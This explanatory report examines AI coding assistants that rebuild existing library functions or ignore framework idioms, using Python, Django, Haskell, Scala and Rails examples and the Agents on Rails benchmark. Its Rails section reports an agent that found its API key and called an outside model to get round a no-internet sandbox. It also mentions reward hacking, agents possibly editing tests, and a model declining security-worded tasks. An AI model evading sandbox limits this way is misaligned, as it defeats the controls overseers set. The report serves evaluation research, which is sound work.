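# AI-written code that works but ignores existing library functions and framework idioms

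## What can be wrong with code that gives the right answer?

Language models, the AI systems behind programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot, often write code that gives correct results but rebuilds something that already exists. The code may duplicate a function in the standard library, which ships with the programming language, or part of a framework such as Rails or Django, which supplies the structure and common parts of an application. It may also duplicate a helper that somebody on the same project has already written. Programmers call the new version hand-rolled. A related fault is ignoring an idiom, the customary way to do a common task in a given language or framework. Human programmers commit both faults too, and neither necessarily makes a program fail, but both leave people with more code to read, check and later change.

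A library is code that other programs can call. Its API (application programming interface) is the set of named functions and options that programmers can use. Frameworks have APIs too, but a framework runs the application itself and calls the programmer's code at set points.

### Three small examples

This Python code finds the ten most frequent words in a list:

```python
counts = {}
for word in words:
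    if word in counts:
        counts[word] += 1
    else:
        counts[word] = 1
top = sorted(counts.items(), key=lambda pair: pair[1], reverse=True)[:10]
```

The first line makes an empty dictionary, a table that stores one value under each key. The loop takes the words one at a time. If a word already has an entry, the loop adds 1 to it; if not, the loop creates an entry with the value 1. The last line sorts the pairs of word and count by their second item, the count, with the largest first, and keeps ten of them. The standard library does all of this in one call:

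```python
from collections import Counter
top = Counter(words).most_common(10)
```

The import line loads `Counter`, a dictionary for tallies. `Counter(words)` counts the words, and `most_common(10)` sorts them and keeps the top ten. Python's manual page for *collections*, the module that contains `Counter`, uses the same call on the text of *Hamlet*. Both versions produce the same ten words, and both list tied words in the order in which they first appeared. They differ if a later line looks up a word that never occurred, because a `Counter` returns 0 and the plain dictionary raises an error. The seven-line version does little harm by itself, but a reader has to work through all seven lines to learn that they only count words.

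The next pair is smaller still. It prints a numbered list:

```python
for i, season in enumerate(seasons):
    print(i + 1, season)
```

```python
for number, season in enumerate(seasons, start=1):
    print(number, season)
```

`enumerate` goes through a list and returns each item with a running count. The count starts at 0 by default, so the first version adds 1 before it prints. Passing `start=1` would make that addition unnecessary, since Python's *Built-in functions* gives the full form as `enumerate(iterable, start=0)`. Hardly anyone would call the missed option a defect. The small risk is that somebody later adds a second line that uses `i`, perhaps in an error message, and forgets the `+ 1`.

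With a framework the stakes go up a little. Here is a web form in Django, a Python framework for websites, that asks for a date:

```python
from datetime import date
from django import forms

class BookingForm(forms.Form):
    day = forms.CharField()

    def clean_day(self):
        text = self.cleaned_data["day"]
        try:
            year, month, day = text.split("-")
            return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
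        except ValueError:
            raise forms.ValidationError("Enter a valid date.")
```

The two import lines fetch Python's date type and Django's form tools. The class defines a form with one field, `day`, which accepts any text. When a visitor submits the form, Django calls `clean_day`. That function takes the text, splits it at the hyphens, turns the three pieces into whole numbers and builds a date from them. If any of those steps fails with a `ValueError`, the visitor sees a message asking for a valid date. Django's own field makes the function unnecessary:

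```python
from django import forms

class BookingForm(forms.Form):
    day = forms.DateField()
```

In Django, a field checks the input, and a widget draws the input element on the page and extracts what the visitor sent, according to Django's *widgets.txt*. `DateField` uses the widget `DateInput` by default. According to Django's reference for form fields, `DateField` also converts the text to a Python date, and it accepts the date formats of the visitor's locale unless the programmer lists others in `input_formats`. A German visitor to a site with German settings can therefore type 24.12.2026, which the hand-rolled version rejects.

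The hand-written version also has a bug. If someone enters an eleven-digit year, Python's `date` raises an `OverflowError`, which `except ValueError` does not catch, so the visitor gets a server error instead of a validation message. A programmer who tested only a few ordinary dates, and perhaps 30 February, would not find it.

Whether a hand-built component is a mistake depends on where it is used. The same Django manual builds a date selector by hand, with separate lists for day, month and year, to teach readers how to combine widgets. Its list of years contains only 2018, 2019 and 2020. That is fine in a lesson, but on a booking page every year in the list would have been in the past since January 2021. The ready-made `SelectDateWidget` offers the current year and the next nine by default. Ready-made parts can also be hard to find. `DateInput` shows a plain text box by default. In *Add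 example to documentation of a DateInput with input_type='date'*, a request to Django's maintainers, dennisvang pointed out that switching on the browser's own date picker is easy but may not be obvious to people who don't know the framework's inner workings.

### A rewrite that differs only for ties

Two pieces of code can look interchangeable and still disagree on some inputs. Suppose a program has to list records from the highest score to the lowest. One way is to sort upwards and then reverse the list, which Python writes as `[::-1]`. The other is to use the sorting function's built-in parameter, `reverse=True`. Take two records that share a score:

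```python
xs = [("Ann", 90), ("Bob", 90)]

def score(record):
    return record[1]

sorted(xs, key=score)[::-1]            # Bob, Ann
sorted(xs, key=score, reverse=True)    # Ann, Bob
```

The parameter `key=score` makes Python compare the records by score alone, so Ann and Bob tie. Python's sort is stable, which means that tied items keep their original order. The sort in the first version therefore leaves Ann before Bob, and the reversal then swaps them. The second version sorts as if every comparison were reversed, which doesn't affect ties, so Ann stays first. D'Aprano (2015), in *Sorting in reverse is not the same as sorting then reversing*, showed the same effect on Python's mailing list with the words "dog" and "DOG", which tie when the sort ignores capitals.

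The order of ties can decide which items make a list. In the word "abracadabra", the letter a occurs five times, and b and r twice each. The counting loop above would return a and b as the top two letters. If it instead sorted in ascending order and reversed the result with `[::-1]`, it would return a and r.

Both versions pass a test with the scores 90, 80 and 70, because no scores tie. It is easy to write a test that cannot fail here. *Sorting HOW TO* (Dalke and Hettinger) includes a short check that `reverse=True` preserves the order of ties. An earlier version of the check left out the `key` parameter, so Python compared whole records, such as `('red', 1)` with `('red', 2)`, and no two were equal. jwilk (2015) reported that the check would have given the same result even with an unstable sort. The current guide includes the `key`.

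The `[::-1]` version can still be correct. If a program stores records from oldest to newest, the reversal puts the newest of the tied records first, which the author may have wanted. For plain whole numbers, the two versions give the same list because equal numbers are interchangeable. But anyone who replaces hand-written code with the built-in option, or the other way round, has to check how the new version orders ties, and the existing tests may not reveal a difference.

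### Clones, agents and pull requests

Researchers call a piece of code that repeats another a code clone, and they usually sort clones into four types by how much the wording has changed:

| Clone | What differs from the original |
|---|---|
| Type 1 | Only spacing, layout and comments |
| Type 2 | Also names, data types and fixed values |
| Type 3 | Also some lines, which the writer added, removed or altered |
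| Type 4 | The wording as a whole; the code does the same job by other means |

Hand-rolled code tends to be a Type-4 clone of the function it replaces, meaning it does the same thing with different code. The counting loop and the implementation of `Counter` may have no lines in common. A tool that searches for similar text finds copied code fairly well but can easily miss this kind of clone.

On a shared project, new code usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews and either accepts into the project or sends back. Many pull requests now come from coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. An agent works inside a harness, the program that gives it its tools, instructions and limits. If the harness allows it, an agent can search the project for an existing helper function before writing anything.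 This matters for judging the fault, because a model that sees only a single prompt has no way to find a helper function elsewhere in the project.

### Errors are a different matter

Much of the earlier research on how models use libraries dealt with outright errors. The most familiar is a call to a function that does not exist. *Uncovering Weaknesses in Neural Code Generation* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which CodeGen2.5, a small model of that period, called `unique()`, which did not exist. Such errors are usually easy to catch because the program stops when it reaches the call, if a checking tool has not already flagged it.

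A model can also call a real function wrongly, such as by passing a string where the function needs a list. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) counts both invented functions and wrong calls as API misuse, which it defines as use that breaks an API's documented contract or the usual expectations about it. Some misuse causes subtly wrong behaviour without an immediate failure. A hand-written loop does not break such a contract, because it does not call the function.

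Their experiment could hardly have turned up hand-rolled code, because a person had already decided that a library call belonged at each spot tested. The researchers took Python and Java code from GitHub, hid either the name of a library function or its arguments, and had StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GitHub Copilot (which then ran on GPT-4) fill the gap. They then classified 3,209 misuses of function names and 3,492 of arguments. A low rate of misuse in this test does not show whether a model left to itself would have called the library or written a loop.

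Hand-rolled code is sometimes slow, but the two problems are separate. The `i + 1` in the numbered list adds almost no running time. A program can also be slow while using only ready-made functions. For example, `{w: words.count(w) for w in words}` counts words with Python's own `count`, but it searches the whole list again for every word. A list of 10,000 words takes 100 million comparisons this way, while the hand-written loop goes through the list once.

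If code gives the right results at an acceptable speed, any remaining objection is a judgement about engineering, and such judgements go out of date. Before version 2.4, Python's sort had no `key` parameter. To sort by one property, programmers put each record in a tuple with that property, sorted the tuples and then extracted the records. Dalke and Hettinger call this an idiom, "Decorate-Sort-Undecorate", and add that the `key` parameter has left little need for it, so code that was good practice in 2003 would look odd in a pull request today.

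### Why tests give both versions the same mark

Comparing a model's code with the text of a reference answer detects when the model takes a different approach, but it marks down good approaches along with bad ones. Lian and colleagues examined failures on CoNaLa, a set of short Python tasks without tests, and found that 33.70% of the answers counted as faulty were correct and simply differed from the reference, for example by using another API. On 115 problems from a second benchmark, HumanEval+, GPT-4 never reproduced the reference text, yet 66.96% of its answers passed every test.

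Running the code is fairer, and it became the usual measure. A test supplies an input, runs the program and compares the output with the expected one, regardless of how the program produced it. For the word list, the loop and the `Counter` call return the same ten pairs, so they get the same mark, and more tests of this kind would not separate them. HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, established this form of scoring with 164 short Python problems; its pass rate is the share of problems on which the model's code passes all the tests. HumanEval+ has about 81 times as many tests, which catch more wrong answers but still don't check how the code reached a right one. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and Chicago released in 2023, applied the same principle to real projects. A model receives a bug report or feature request from a project on GitHub and has to change the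 code so that the tests for that request pass and the project's other tests keep passing. A change that adds a new date parser when the project already has one can get full marks. Maintainers do reject some changes that pass every test, however, and newer benchmarks have begun to score more than the output.

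## Which library functions and language features do models fail to use?

Researchers have looked for what models leave unused by comparing their single functions and short programs with what a good programmer would have written. They have also read the complaints that developers leave in project histories. The resulting lists cover small points of style well but library functions poorly. None of the three studies below measured how often a model wrote its own code when it could have called a suitable function. The clearest examples of that come from individual developers.

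### Short Python programs

The most detailed of these lists for Python describes models that few people would choose now. *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines 492 answers to the 164 HumanEval+ problems from CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and CodeGemma-7B, three small open models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, first assessed each answer. Two researchers then checked these assessments against the code, the task and the test results, and added faults that the model had missed. They developed their labels from scratch together on 196 answers, then labelled the rest separately. Their agreement on the detailed labels was 0.735 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

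They ended up with 19 kinds of fault. Their word "inefficiency" includes plain errors, and those dominate the sample: 68.5% of the answers had faulty logic, and more than a third had no meaningful logic at all. The figures for style therefore come from code that mostly did not do its job, and they are a poor guide to code that passes its tests. These are the labels closest to an unused library function or language feature, with the percentages turned back into counts:

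| Label | Answers, of 492 | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Wasteful use of memory | 92 | Building a whole list where Python could produce the items one at a time |
| Unnecessary `else` | 86 | An `else` after a branch that has already returned |
| Hard to read | 18 | Several operations packed into one line |
| Unnecessary conditional block | 15 | `if n > 0: return True`, `else: return False`, instead of `return n > 0` |
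| Duplicated code | 12 | The same block in two places |

The count of 92 answers under the memory label does not show how many missed a chance to use a generator expression, the language feature that produces items one at a time. The label also includes functions that call themselves so deeply that they may run out of memory, and the two faults have no separate counts.

The list has no entry for a missed library function. Such a fault can still turn up under another heading, as in an example that Abbassi and colleagues give of code that is hard to read. With its variables renamed, the line multiplies the odd digits of a number like this:

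```python
reduce(lambda a, b: a * b, [int(d) for d in str(n) if int(d) % 2 == 1])
```

The part in square brackets turns the number into text, goes through the digits and keeps the odd ones. `reduce` then combines them two at a time, using a lambda, a small function without a name, that multiplies its two inputs. Python has had a ready-made function for the multiplication, `math.prod`, since version 3.8 in 2019:

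```python
math.prod(int(d) for d in str(n) if int(d) % 2 == 1)
```

A labeller can fairly call the `reduce` line unreadable, and the taxonomy then counts it as a readability problem. Finding out how often models overlook `math.prod` would therefore require going back to the code. Replacing the line with `math.prod` also changes the result when a number has no odd digits. For 2468, the `reduce` line stops with an error, while `math.prod` returns 1.

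Abbassi and colleagues, citing other papers, write that models' code has much the same inefficiencies as people's code. They did not label any human answers, so their data cannot show whether a person solving the same 164 problems would have written fewer needless `else` branches.

### Haskell, and what a style warning means

Linters, which check code for likely faults and poor style without running it, can cover far more code than two people can. *Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) used them to study functional programming. In functional languages such as Haskell and OCaml, programmers mostly build results by applying functions to values. In imperative code, the usual style in Java, they write a series of commands that change variables. Scala allows both, but its programmers customarily favour the functional style.

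The researchers took 721 programming puzzles from the website LeetCode and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 for one solution to each in Haskell, OCaml, Scala and Java. They ran GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off. They asked for a correct program that would pass all the tests, and did not mention style. Then they ran the tests and put the solutions through the usual checking tools for each language. They called a solution clean only if it raised no warning of any kind. Among the solutions that passed all the tests, the clean share was:

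| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 22% | 46% | 45% |
| OCaml | 63% | 61% | 44% |
| Scala | 61% | 77% | 57% |
| Java | 58% | 63% | 51% |

So more than half of the correct Haskell programs from GPT-4o and GPT-5 had at least one warning. The two commonest faults that the researchers counted were unnecessary lambdas (37 times) and missed eta reductions (36 times). Here is an unnecessary lambda, followed by the same code without it:

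```haskell
map (\n -> abs n) numbers
map abs numbers
```

`map` applies a function to every item of a list, and `abs` removes a minus sign. The lambda, which begins with the backslash, takes a number `n` and passes it to `abs`. `abs` already takes a number, so `map` can use it directly without the lambda.

Eta reduction removes an argument that a function only passes on:

```haskell
shout text = map toUpper text
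shout = map toUpper
```

The longer definition takes a text and passes it to `map toUpper`, which converts every letter to uppercase. In Haskell, `map toUpper` is itself a function that takes a text, so the programmer can leave `text` out on both sides of the definition.

In both examples the author has found the right function and only wraps it in a few extra characters, so neither fault is really hand-rolled code. Haskell's linter, HLint, does have suggestions for functions the author overlooked. If someone pairs up two lists with `zip` and then combines each pair with `map`, HLint suggests `zipWith`, which does both steps at once. It can also suggest `map` in place of a hand-written recursion, in which a function works through a list by calling itself. Lang and colleagues list both suggestions among the rules they used, but don't report how often either appeared.

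The counts they do report leave most of the warnings unexplained. Their figures imply that roughly 340 correct Haskell programs from the three models had a warning. Even if each of the 73 lambdas and missed reductions had been in a different correct program, they would account for only about a fifth of those programs. Redundant brackets were also common, and the Haskell compiler warned of unused variables and of cases that a function did not handle. A missing case or a redundant pair of brackets is enough to make a program unclean, though the missing case may matter much more. In OCaml, most of the warnings came from a formatting tool and were about things like surplus semicolons and parentheses.

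Lang and colleagues read the table as a decline from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They suggest that GPT-5 sacrifices style to get more programs right, and compare this to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. But the difference could also come from which puzzles each model solved. GPT-5 solved about 90 more of the Haskell puzzles than GPT-4o did, and the extra ones were probably harder. Harder puzzles tend to need longer programs, which have more places for a warning. Comparing the two models only on puzzles that both solved would help to separate these explanations.

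Style also improved when the researchers sent programs back with a message that the code had quality problems and was not idiomatic. The clean share of GPT-5's correct Haskell programs rose from 45% to 58%, and reached 63% with specific instructions for each kind of warning. In OCaml, GPT-5's clean share rose from 44% to 87% and then 91% with the same two steps. But GPT-4o's clean share in Scala fell from 77% to 61% after the general message and was 66% with the specific instructions.

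### Java habits in Scala

Lang and colleagues also looked for what they call imperative bias, the habit of writing functional languages as if they were Java. In Scala, the most common warning, with 236 cases, was for the keyword `return`, which is seldom needed because a Scala function returns the value of its last expression.

One of their Scala examples comes much closer to the subject of this report than the lambdas do. A function has to find a user by name in a table and deal with the possibility that there is no such user. The imperative version checks first, and returns `null`, a marker for "nothing", if the check fails:

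```scala
if (users.contains(name)) users(name) else null
```

Scala's tables already have a method for this:

```scala
users.get(name)
```

`get` returns an `Option`, a container that holds either the user or nothing. The calling code has to extract the user before using it, which makes the empty case harder to forget. With `null`, a forgotten check can crash the program later. Here the library function is both shorter and safer than the hand-written code.

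To estimate how common the bias is, the researchers searched all the generated code for certain keywords and constructs. They found imperative patterns in 94% of GPT-5's Scala programs, 88% of its Haskell programs and 80% of its OCaml programs. For GPT-4o, the figures were 88%, 63% and 42%. The Scala result is believable because they searched for constructs such as loops and `var`, which declares a mutable variable.

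The Haskell figure deserves less trust because a keyword search can't show whether a `let` reflects imperative habits. The patterns there included "manual let-bindings" and frequent use of `if`. But a `let` in Haskell gives a name to a value that never changes, which is good functional style. One of the HLint rules in the study recommends `let` in some places, and the researchers' own model answer for Haskell contains one.

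Worse, the Haskell model answer is incorrect. The puzzle is about removing pairs of numbers from a list so that every pair has the same score, but the "preferred" functional version drops the first and last items until fewer than two remain, without checking any scores. It therefore returns half the length of the list, rounded down, whatever the list contains. The OCaml model answer avoids a mutable array, but it builds its first row by adding each number to the end of a list, and OCaml copies the existing list each time. A programmer could reasonably prefer the array. Replacing a loop with `users.get(name)` is an easy decision, but in these two rewrites the customary style had drawbacks.

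There is no human figure to compare with the 45% either, because Lang and colleagues didn't run the same linters on people's solutions. People who come to Scala from Java presumably write `return` too.

### What developers complain about

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) draws on developers' own records rather than puzzles and benchmark problems, which are a narrow sample of programming. The researchers searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for commits, or saved changes, in which developers' messages blamed an AI tool for a problem. Of 914 matches, 230 were real repairs of AI-written code. The researchers also found 453 exchanges about a mistake in the code in 299 shared ChatGPT conversations, and interviewed 20 people who use AI to program. At least two researchers examined each item. The resulting taxonomy has 87 types of issue.

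The study records many problems with APIs, but most are errors a model made while trying to use a library. The researchers counted 36 cases in which a model used the wrong API and 32 in which it called the right one with wrong parameters. In one commit, a developer explained that Copilot's code called `selectRelevantChunks()` where it should have called `selectChunks()`. In a conversation about a Python library for reading the keyboard, the model's code passed the number 20 to detect the Caps Lock key, but 20 stands for the letter T in that library. Nearly 70 more cases, which the researchers classified as compilation errors, involved functions or attributes that did not exist.

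Code that reimplements existing code is harder to spot, although two types in the taxonomy can include it. One is "Did not use available API". The other, duplicated or unneeded code, has 26 cases, some of them trivial, such as the same statement on two consecutive lines. But one developer told ChatGPT that a component called `PromptDescriptorViewer` "got reimplemented in TasksLists, but it should be reused instead". Reports rarely identify the specific part of a program that the model rebuilt, as this one does.

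The low numbers may mean that models seldom rebuild existing code. I would be wrong to conclude that from this search, however,

 because the way the researchers found their cases favours errors. A commit message had to contain a word for a repair, a word such as "bug", "issue" or "error", a phrase such as "caused by", and the name of an AI tool. "Fixed bug introduced by Copilot" matches. A developer who replaces a working loop with `Counter` is more likely to write "simplify word count", which does not. For the conversations, the researchers looked for replies in which ChatGPT apologised, and then kept only exchanges where it admitted a mistake or the user pointed one out. A user who is happy with a working loop has nothing to point out.

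The interviews suggest that people notice some repetition in AI-written code without writing a commit message about it. Maintainability and readability made up 11.8% of all the cases, yet 19 of the 20 people interviewed brought up problems of that kind, and half of them called duplicated code a persistent problem. Some of this difference comes from the questions, since the interviewers started with open questions and then asked about the taxonomy's main categories.

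The 58 researchers and practitioners surveyed by Abbassi and colleagues also emphasized errors. Before seeing the list of faults, 19 said they had met wrong logic, and 13 mentioned outdated functions or a mixture of library versions. They later rated how important it was to deal with each fault, giving partly wrong logic 3.88 out of 5, duplicated code 3.02 and the needless `else` 2.59.

Tufano and colleagues' only evidence about human programmers is the opinions of their interviewees. Eight of the 20 thought that many faults in AI-written code resembled those that people make, and three compared the faults to the work of junior developers.

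### Three thousand lines for a wiki

In a much larger case, a developer used Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, for a project to correct typos on Fandom, a site that hosts wikis about games, films and other topics. According to firef1y1203's short summary of the developer's account, *Claude rewrites 3,000 lines of Python instead of importing existing libraries*, Claude had written about 3,000 lines of Python by the end of the day. The code did the work of two existing libraries, pywikibot and mwparserfromhell, and of RETF, a set of typo corrections that Wikipedia's editors maintain. The developer complained that Claude "didn't web search for prior art once".

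Fandom runs on MediaWiki, the same software as Wikipedia. Pywikibot is a Python library for working with MediaWiki sites, and a programmer can install it with one command. mwparserfromhell reads wikitext, the notation in which editors write links, headings and templates. The two work together, as mwparserfromhell's *Integration* guide shows. A program that fetches a page and removes the notation needs only a few lines:

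```python
import pywikibot
import mwparserfromhell

page = pywikibot.Page(pywikibot.Site(), "Some article")
plain = mwparserfromhell.parse(page.text).strip_code()
```

`Site()` selects the wiki, which the programmer must set up beforehand, and `Page` represents one article on it. `parse` turns the article's wikitext into a searchable structure, and `strip_code` returns the readable text without the markup. Instead of using `parse` and `strip_code`, Claude wrote a 122-line function to strip wikitext. It also made its own 18-entry dictionary of typing errors.

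A quickly written parser is a poor choice for wikitext because templates can contain other templates, links can contain formatting, and editors make mistakes in all of them. A bot that misreads the notation may try to correct a file name or part of a template and damage the page. In the summary, firef1y1203 doesn't report whether Claude's code did anything like this, or what instructions the developer gave the model. If the developer had forbidden new packages, or the harness had no internet access, writing the code by hand would have been much easier to defend. The complaint that Claude didn't search the web suggests that it could have, but doesn't establish it.

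Even with the full instructions, a single case could only show that a recent model can overlook well-known libraries. It can't show how often this happens, and neither can a collection of such stories, because people rarely post about the times Claude used a library like pywikibot as expected. To measure the rate, someone has to set many tasks in which a known feature is the natural choice and count how often models use it, as one Rails benchmark does.

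Other developers describe the same problem in less detail. In *Disposable Software*, a developer recalls reviewing a 3,000-line pull request that reimplemented services already in the company's code. It had tests and good documentation, but the reviewer thought an import statement could have replaced it. The post also mentions scripts of 300 to 500 lines that read and add up data from CSV or JSON files, which many existing tools can do. It attributes the problem to asking a model for new code being easier than searching for old code, so the user's behavior is part of the explanation.

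Sometimes the developer wants new code rather than a library. In *Building My Own Tools Instead of Reusing*, a developer describes increasingly writing small applications with AI instead of using open-source libraries, because this is quicker than reading someone else's code and adapting to its design. The developer also observes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does not encourage reuse. Someone who later finds a custom parser in one of these applications could easily mistake it for the model's oversight, even though the developer had decided against a library before the model wrote any code.

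## Do coding agents use what a framework already provides?

Agents on Rails is a benchmark of small programming tasks, each of which suits a built-in feature of the Rails framework. It measures how often a model uses that feature without a hint. In the September 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest rate, using the intended feature unprompted in only 41% of its runs, although it solved 92% of them.

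The Rails Foundation, which promotes the framework, commissioned the benchmark from Evil Martians, a software consultancy. According to the foundation's *Agents on Rails* (2026), it wanted to know which models write good Rails code, what they cost, and whether they use current Rails APIs.

### How a run works

The 21 tasks in the first stage all concern Writebook, an existing Rails application for publishing books online. *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev, Petrov and Turner, 2026) describes the four parts of each task. The first is a patch that plants a bug or removes a feature. The second is a written instruction that describes the problem as a colleague might, for example as a bug report or a security finding, and never names the Rails feature. The other two are a reference solution and a hidden test.

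*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 13 August 2026) reports a first round of tests on eight models, with three runs per task, or 63 runs per model and 504 in all. Every model works through the same plain agent, miniswen, whose only tool is a command line. Each model gets the same prompt and the same limits on steps and cost, and runs at its provider's default reasoning effort. When the agent finishes, the harness restores the original test files, in case the agent changed them, and runs the hidden tests, which check only what the application does. A separate score, API recall, records whether the model used the intended feature unprompted.

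The agent has no internet access except to reach its own model, so it cannot look up the Rails manual online. Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) write in *Agents on Rails* that this leaves the agent alone with its "inner Rails knowledge". That is slightly too strong, because the application needs Rails to run, and the agent can search the copy on the machine.

In a later stage of the benchmark, one model, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, also got round the block. It found the agent's API key and used it to call another model that could search the web for the application's source code. Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026, *Agents on Rails*) then rechecked all 2,300 recorded runs and found no other model that had tried this, so the recall figures below don't seem to depend on outside help.

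### An untidy email address

One of the 21 tasks turns on `quote_column_name`, a Rails method that puts quotation marks around the name of a database column before the name goes into a query. In their post of 2 September, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) don't describe the task itself, but it is easy to see how someone could write such a thing by hand:

```ruby
'"' + name.gsub('"', '""') + '"'
connection.quote_column_name(name)
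```

The first line doubles any quotation mark inside the name and adds one at each end. That works in SQLite and PostgreSQL, but MySQL normally requires backticks. The Rails method in the second line uses the correct marks for the current database.

*Run the Rails Agent Benchmark Yourself* (Medeiros, 2026) includes a complete sample task, with its request, both kinds of answer and some of its tests. Medeiros wrote it in the benchmark's format, but it is not one of the official 21 tasks. The request is a complaint from a support team. A user signs up as `Ada@Example.COM`, with a stray space at the end. A week later she returns and types `ada@example.com`, and the site reports that no such account exists. She signs up again, so the database has two records for one person, although the application is supposed to allow each address only once.

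A model might add this line to the code for users:

```ruby
before_save { self.email = email.strip.downcase }
```

`strip` removes spaces from both ends of the address, and `downcase` converts it to lowercase. `before_save` makes Rails run this code each time before it stores a user, so new addresses are saved in a tidy form. But Rails checks for duplicates before it runs this code, so it compares the untidy address with the tidy ones and accepts the duplicate. A search for an untidy address also still finds no user.

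Rails has had a feature for this since version 7.1:

```ruby
normalizes :email, with: ->(email) { email.strip.downcase }
```

`normalizes` applies the same clean-up when the program assigns an address to a user, which is early enough for the uniqueness check. It also cleans up addresses used in searches. Medeiros's hidden test makes five checks, and `normalizes` passes them all. The `before_save` line passes the two checks on the stored address and fails the other three. One of the failed checks is that a search for `" ADA@Example.com "` should find Ada.

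This test catches the hand-rolled line because the line does only part of the job. It could also fail a reasonable fix. In a larger application, a programmer might clean up the address in the login code before searching for the user. Ada could then log in, but the test would still fail because it searches the user records directly with the untidy address.

The one-line Rails answer is also not enough on a live site, because `normalizes` does not rewrite addresses already in the database. If Ada's old record still contains capitals and the database is case-sensitive, a search for the normalized address will miss it, so somebody has to convert the old records too.

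The example also shows that the recall score covers only the feature the task's author had in mind. A run without recall may still use plenty of other Rails features, including common ones like `before_save`.

### Recalled, found, passed over or hand-rolled

The August report describes the outcomes only in passing. It mentions runs that recalled the feature, runs with hand-rolled solutions, and runs that "met the API and shipped something else anyway". The September post sorts the runs under four labels. Neither post defines them formally or explains how the team assigned them, so the meanings in this table are the likely ones:

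| Outcome | Likely meaning | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled unprompted | The model used the feature before any command had printed its name | 26 | 20 | 21 |
| Found in output | The name turned up in a command's output, and the model used the feature | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Passed over | The name turned up, and the model submitted something else | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Hand-rolled | The name never turned up, and the model wrote its own version | 8 | 14 | 12 |
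| No patch | The model submitted no change | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Claude Fable 5.1's 41% recall comes from 26 of 63 runs. A maintainer will care more about whether the code uses the feature than about how the model came to think of it. If the labels mean what they seem to, Fable 5.1 used the feature in 35 runs, or 56%, and Claude Opus 5 used it in 34. The two models are much closer in how often they used the feature than in recall.

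Fable 5.1 did not use the intended feature in the other 28 runs. It failed five runs in total, so at least 23 of those 28 passed the hidden tests.

The broader count also qualifies the August report's claim that even the best model hand-rolls its solution in most runs. Claude Fable 5, which had the highest recall at the time, does so in most runs only if the passed-over runs count as hand-rolled. Together, the hand-rolled and passed-over runs make up 33 of its 60 runs with a patch. For Opus 5, they make up 29 of 63, a little under half.

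The label "passed over" doesn't show whether the model considered a method and rejected it. A search through the Rails source code can print hundreds of lines, and the right method's name may be in one of them without the model noticing it. These counts also don't explain why models leave available code unused.

### From 8% to 41%

Recall in the first report ranged from 8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 35% for Fable 5. Later posts in August added more models, and Fable 5.1 raised the top figure to 41% in September. The models with recall figures in these posts are:

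| Model | Runs solved, of 63 | API recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 (92%) | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 (92%) | 32% or 35% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 (90%) | 33% or 35% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52 (83%) | 33% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (tested as "ox-alpha") | 52 (83%) | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 (79%) | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 (76%) | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44 (70%) | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41 (65%) | 8% |

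Two models have two figures each because the posts report different results. On 13 August, Fable 5 had the highest recall, at 35%. Four days later, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported the highest recall for Opus 5, at 35%, and 33% for Fable 5. In September, the figures were 35% for Fable 5 and 32% for Opus 5.

Fable 5's recall changes because the two figures count different numbers of runs. It recalled the feature in 21 runs, which is 35% of the 60 runs where it submitted a patch and 33% of all 63. The three runs without a patch were probably its three attempts at a task worded like a security test, which it refused.

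That doesn't work for Opus 5, because all 63 of its runs have a label in September. Twenty recalled runs out of 63 is 32%, while 35% would be 22 runs. The labels on two runs seem to have changed between August and September, but neither post mentions a correction. Two runs are enough to decide whether Opus 5 or Fable 5 comes first. Kryukov and Petrov have published the raw runs, with every command and code change, so others can recount them.

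Small differences in the table mean little. Kryukov and Petrov advise readers to treat a model's solve rate as 21 observations with about five points of noise, since three attempts at one task are not independent. Recall was measured on the same few tasks, and chance alone could explain why Fable 5.1 recalled the feature in five more runs than Fable 5. The gap between 5 runs for DeepSeek and 26 for Fable 5.1 is too large for chance alone to explain.

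The September post mentions one qualitative change. Fable 5.1 was the first model to mention `quote_column_name` unprompted. That method is nearly as old as Active Record, the part of Rails that deals with databases, so the improvement doesn't come only from newer models knowing newer features.

A later model might also do well because it has trained on the tasks, which have been public since August along with their tests. According to Ruby AI News (2026), the repository contains a canary, a unique string that lets AI companies find the files and leave them out of training data, but this works only if the companies check for it. Fable 5.1 came out less than three weeks after the tasks did, so training on them is unlikely to explain its score, but the problem will matter more for models released since.

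These percentages don't measure how often models hand-roll code in everyday Rails work, because every task was built around a feature that fits. In ordinary work, many changes have no such feature, and for many others the right feature is obvious. Writebook is also a single application with a simple setup that doesn't, for example, use several databases. The reports give no results for human Rails programmers, some of whom would surely have written the `before_save` line too.

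### Does using the framework help a run to pass?

In the first round, runs in which the model recalled the framework's feature passed 92% of the time, and runs in which it wrote its own version passed 87%. Kryukov and Petrov presented this as evidence that using the framework's feature helps. Medeiros objects that the five-point difference is only a correlation, since the models with the best recall tend to be stronger in general.

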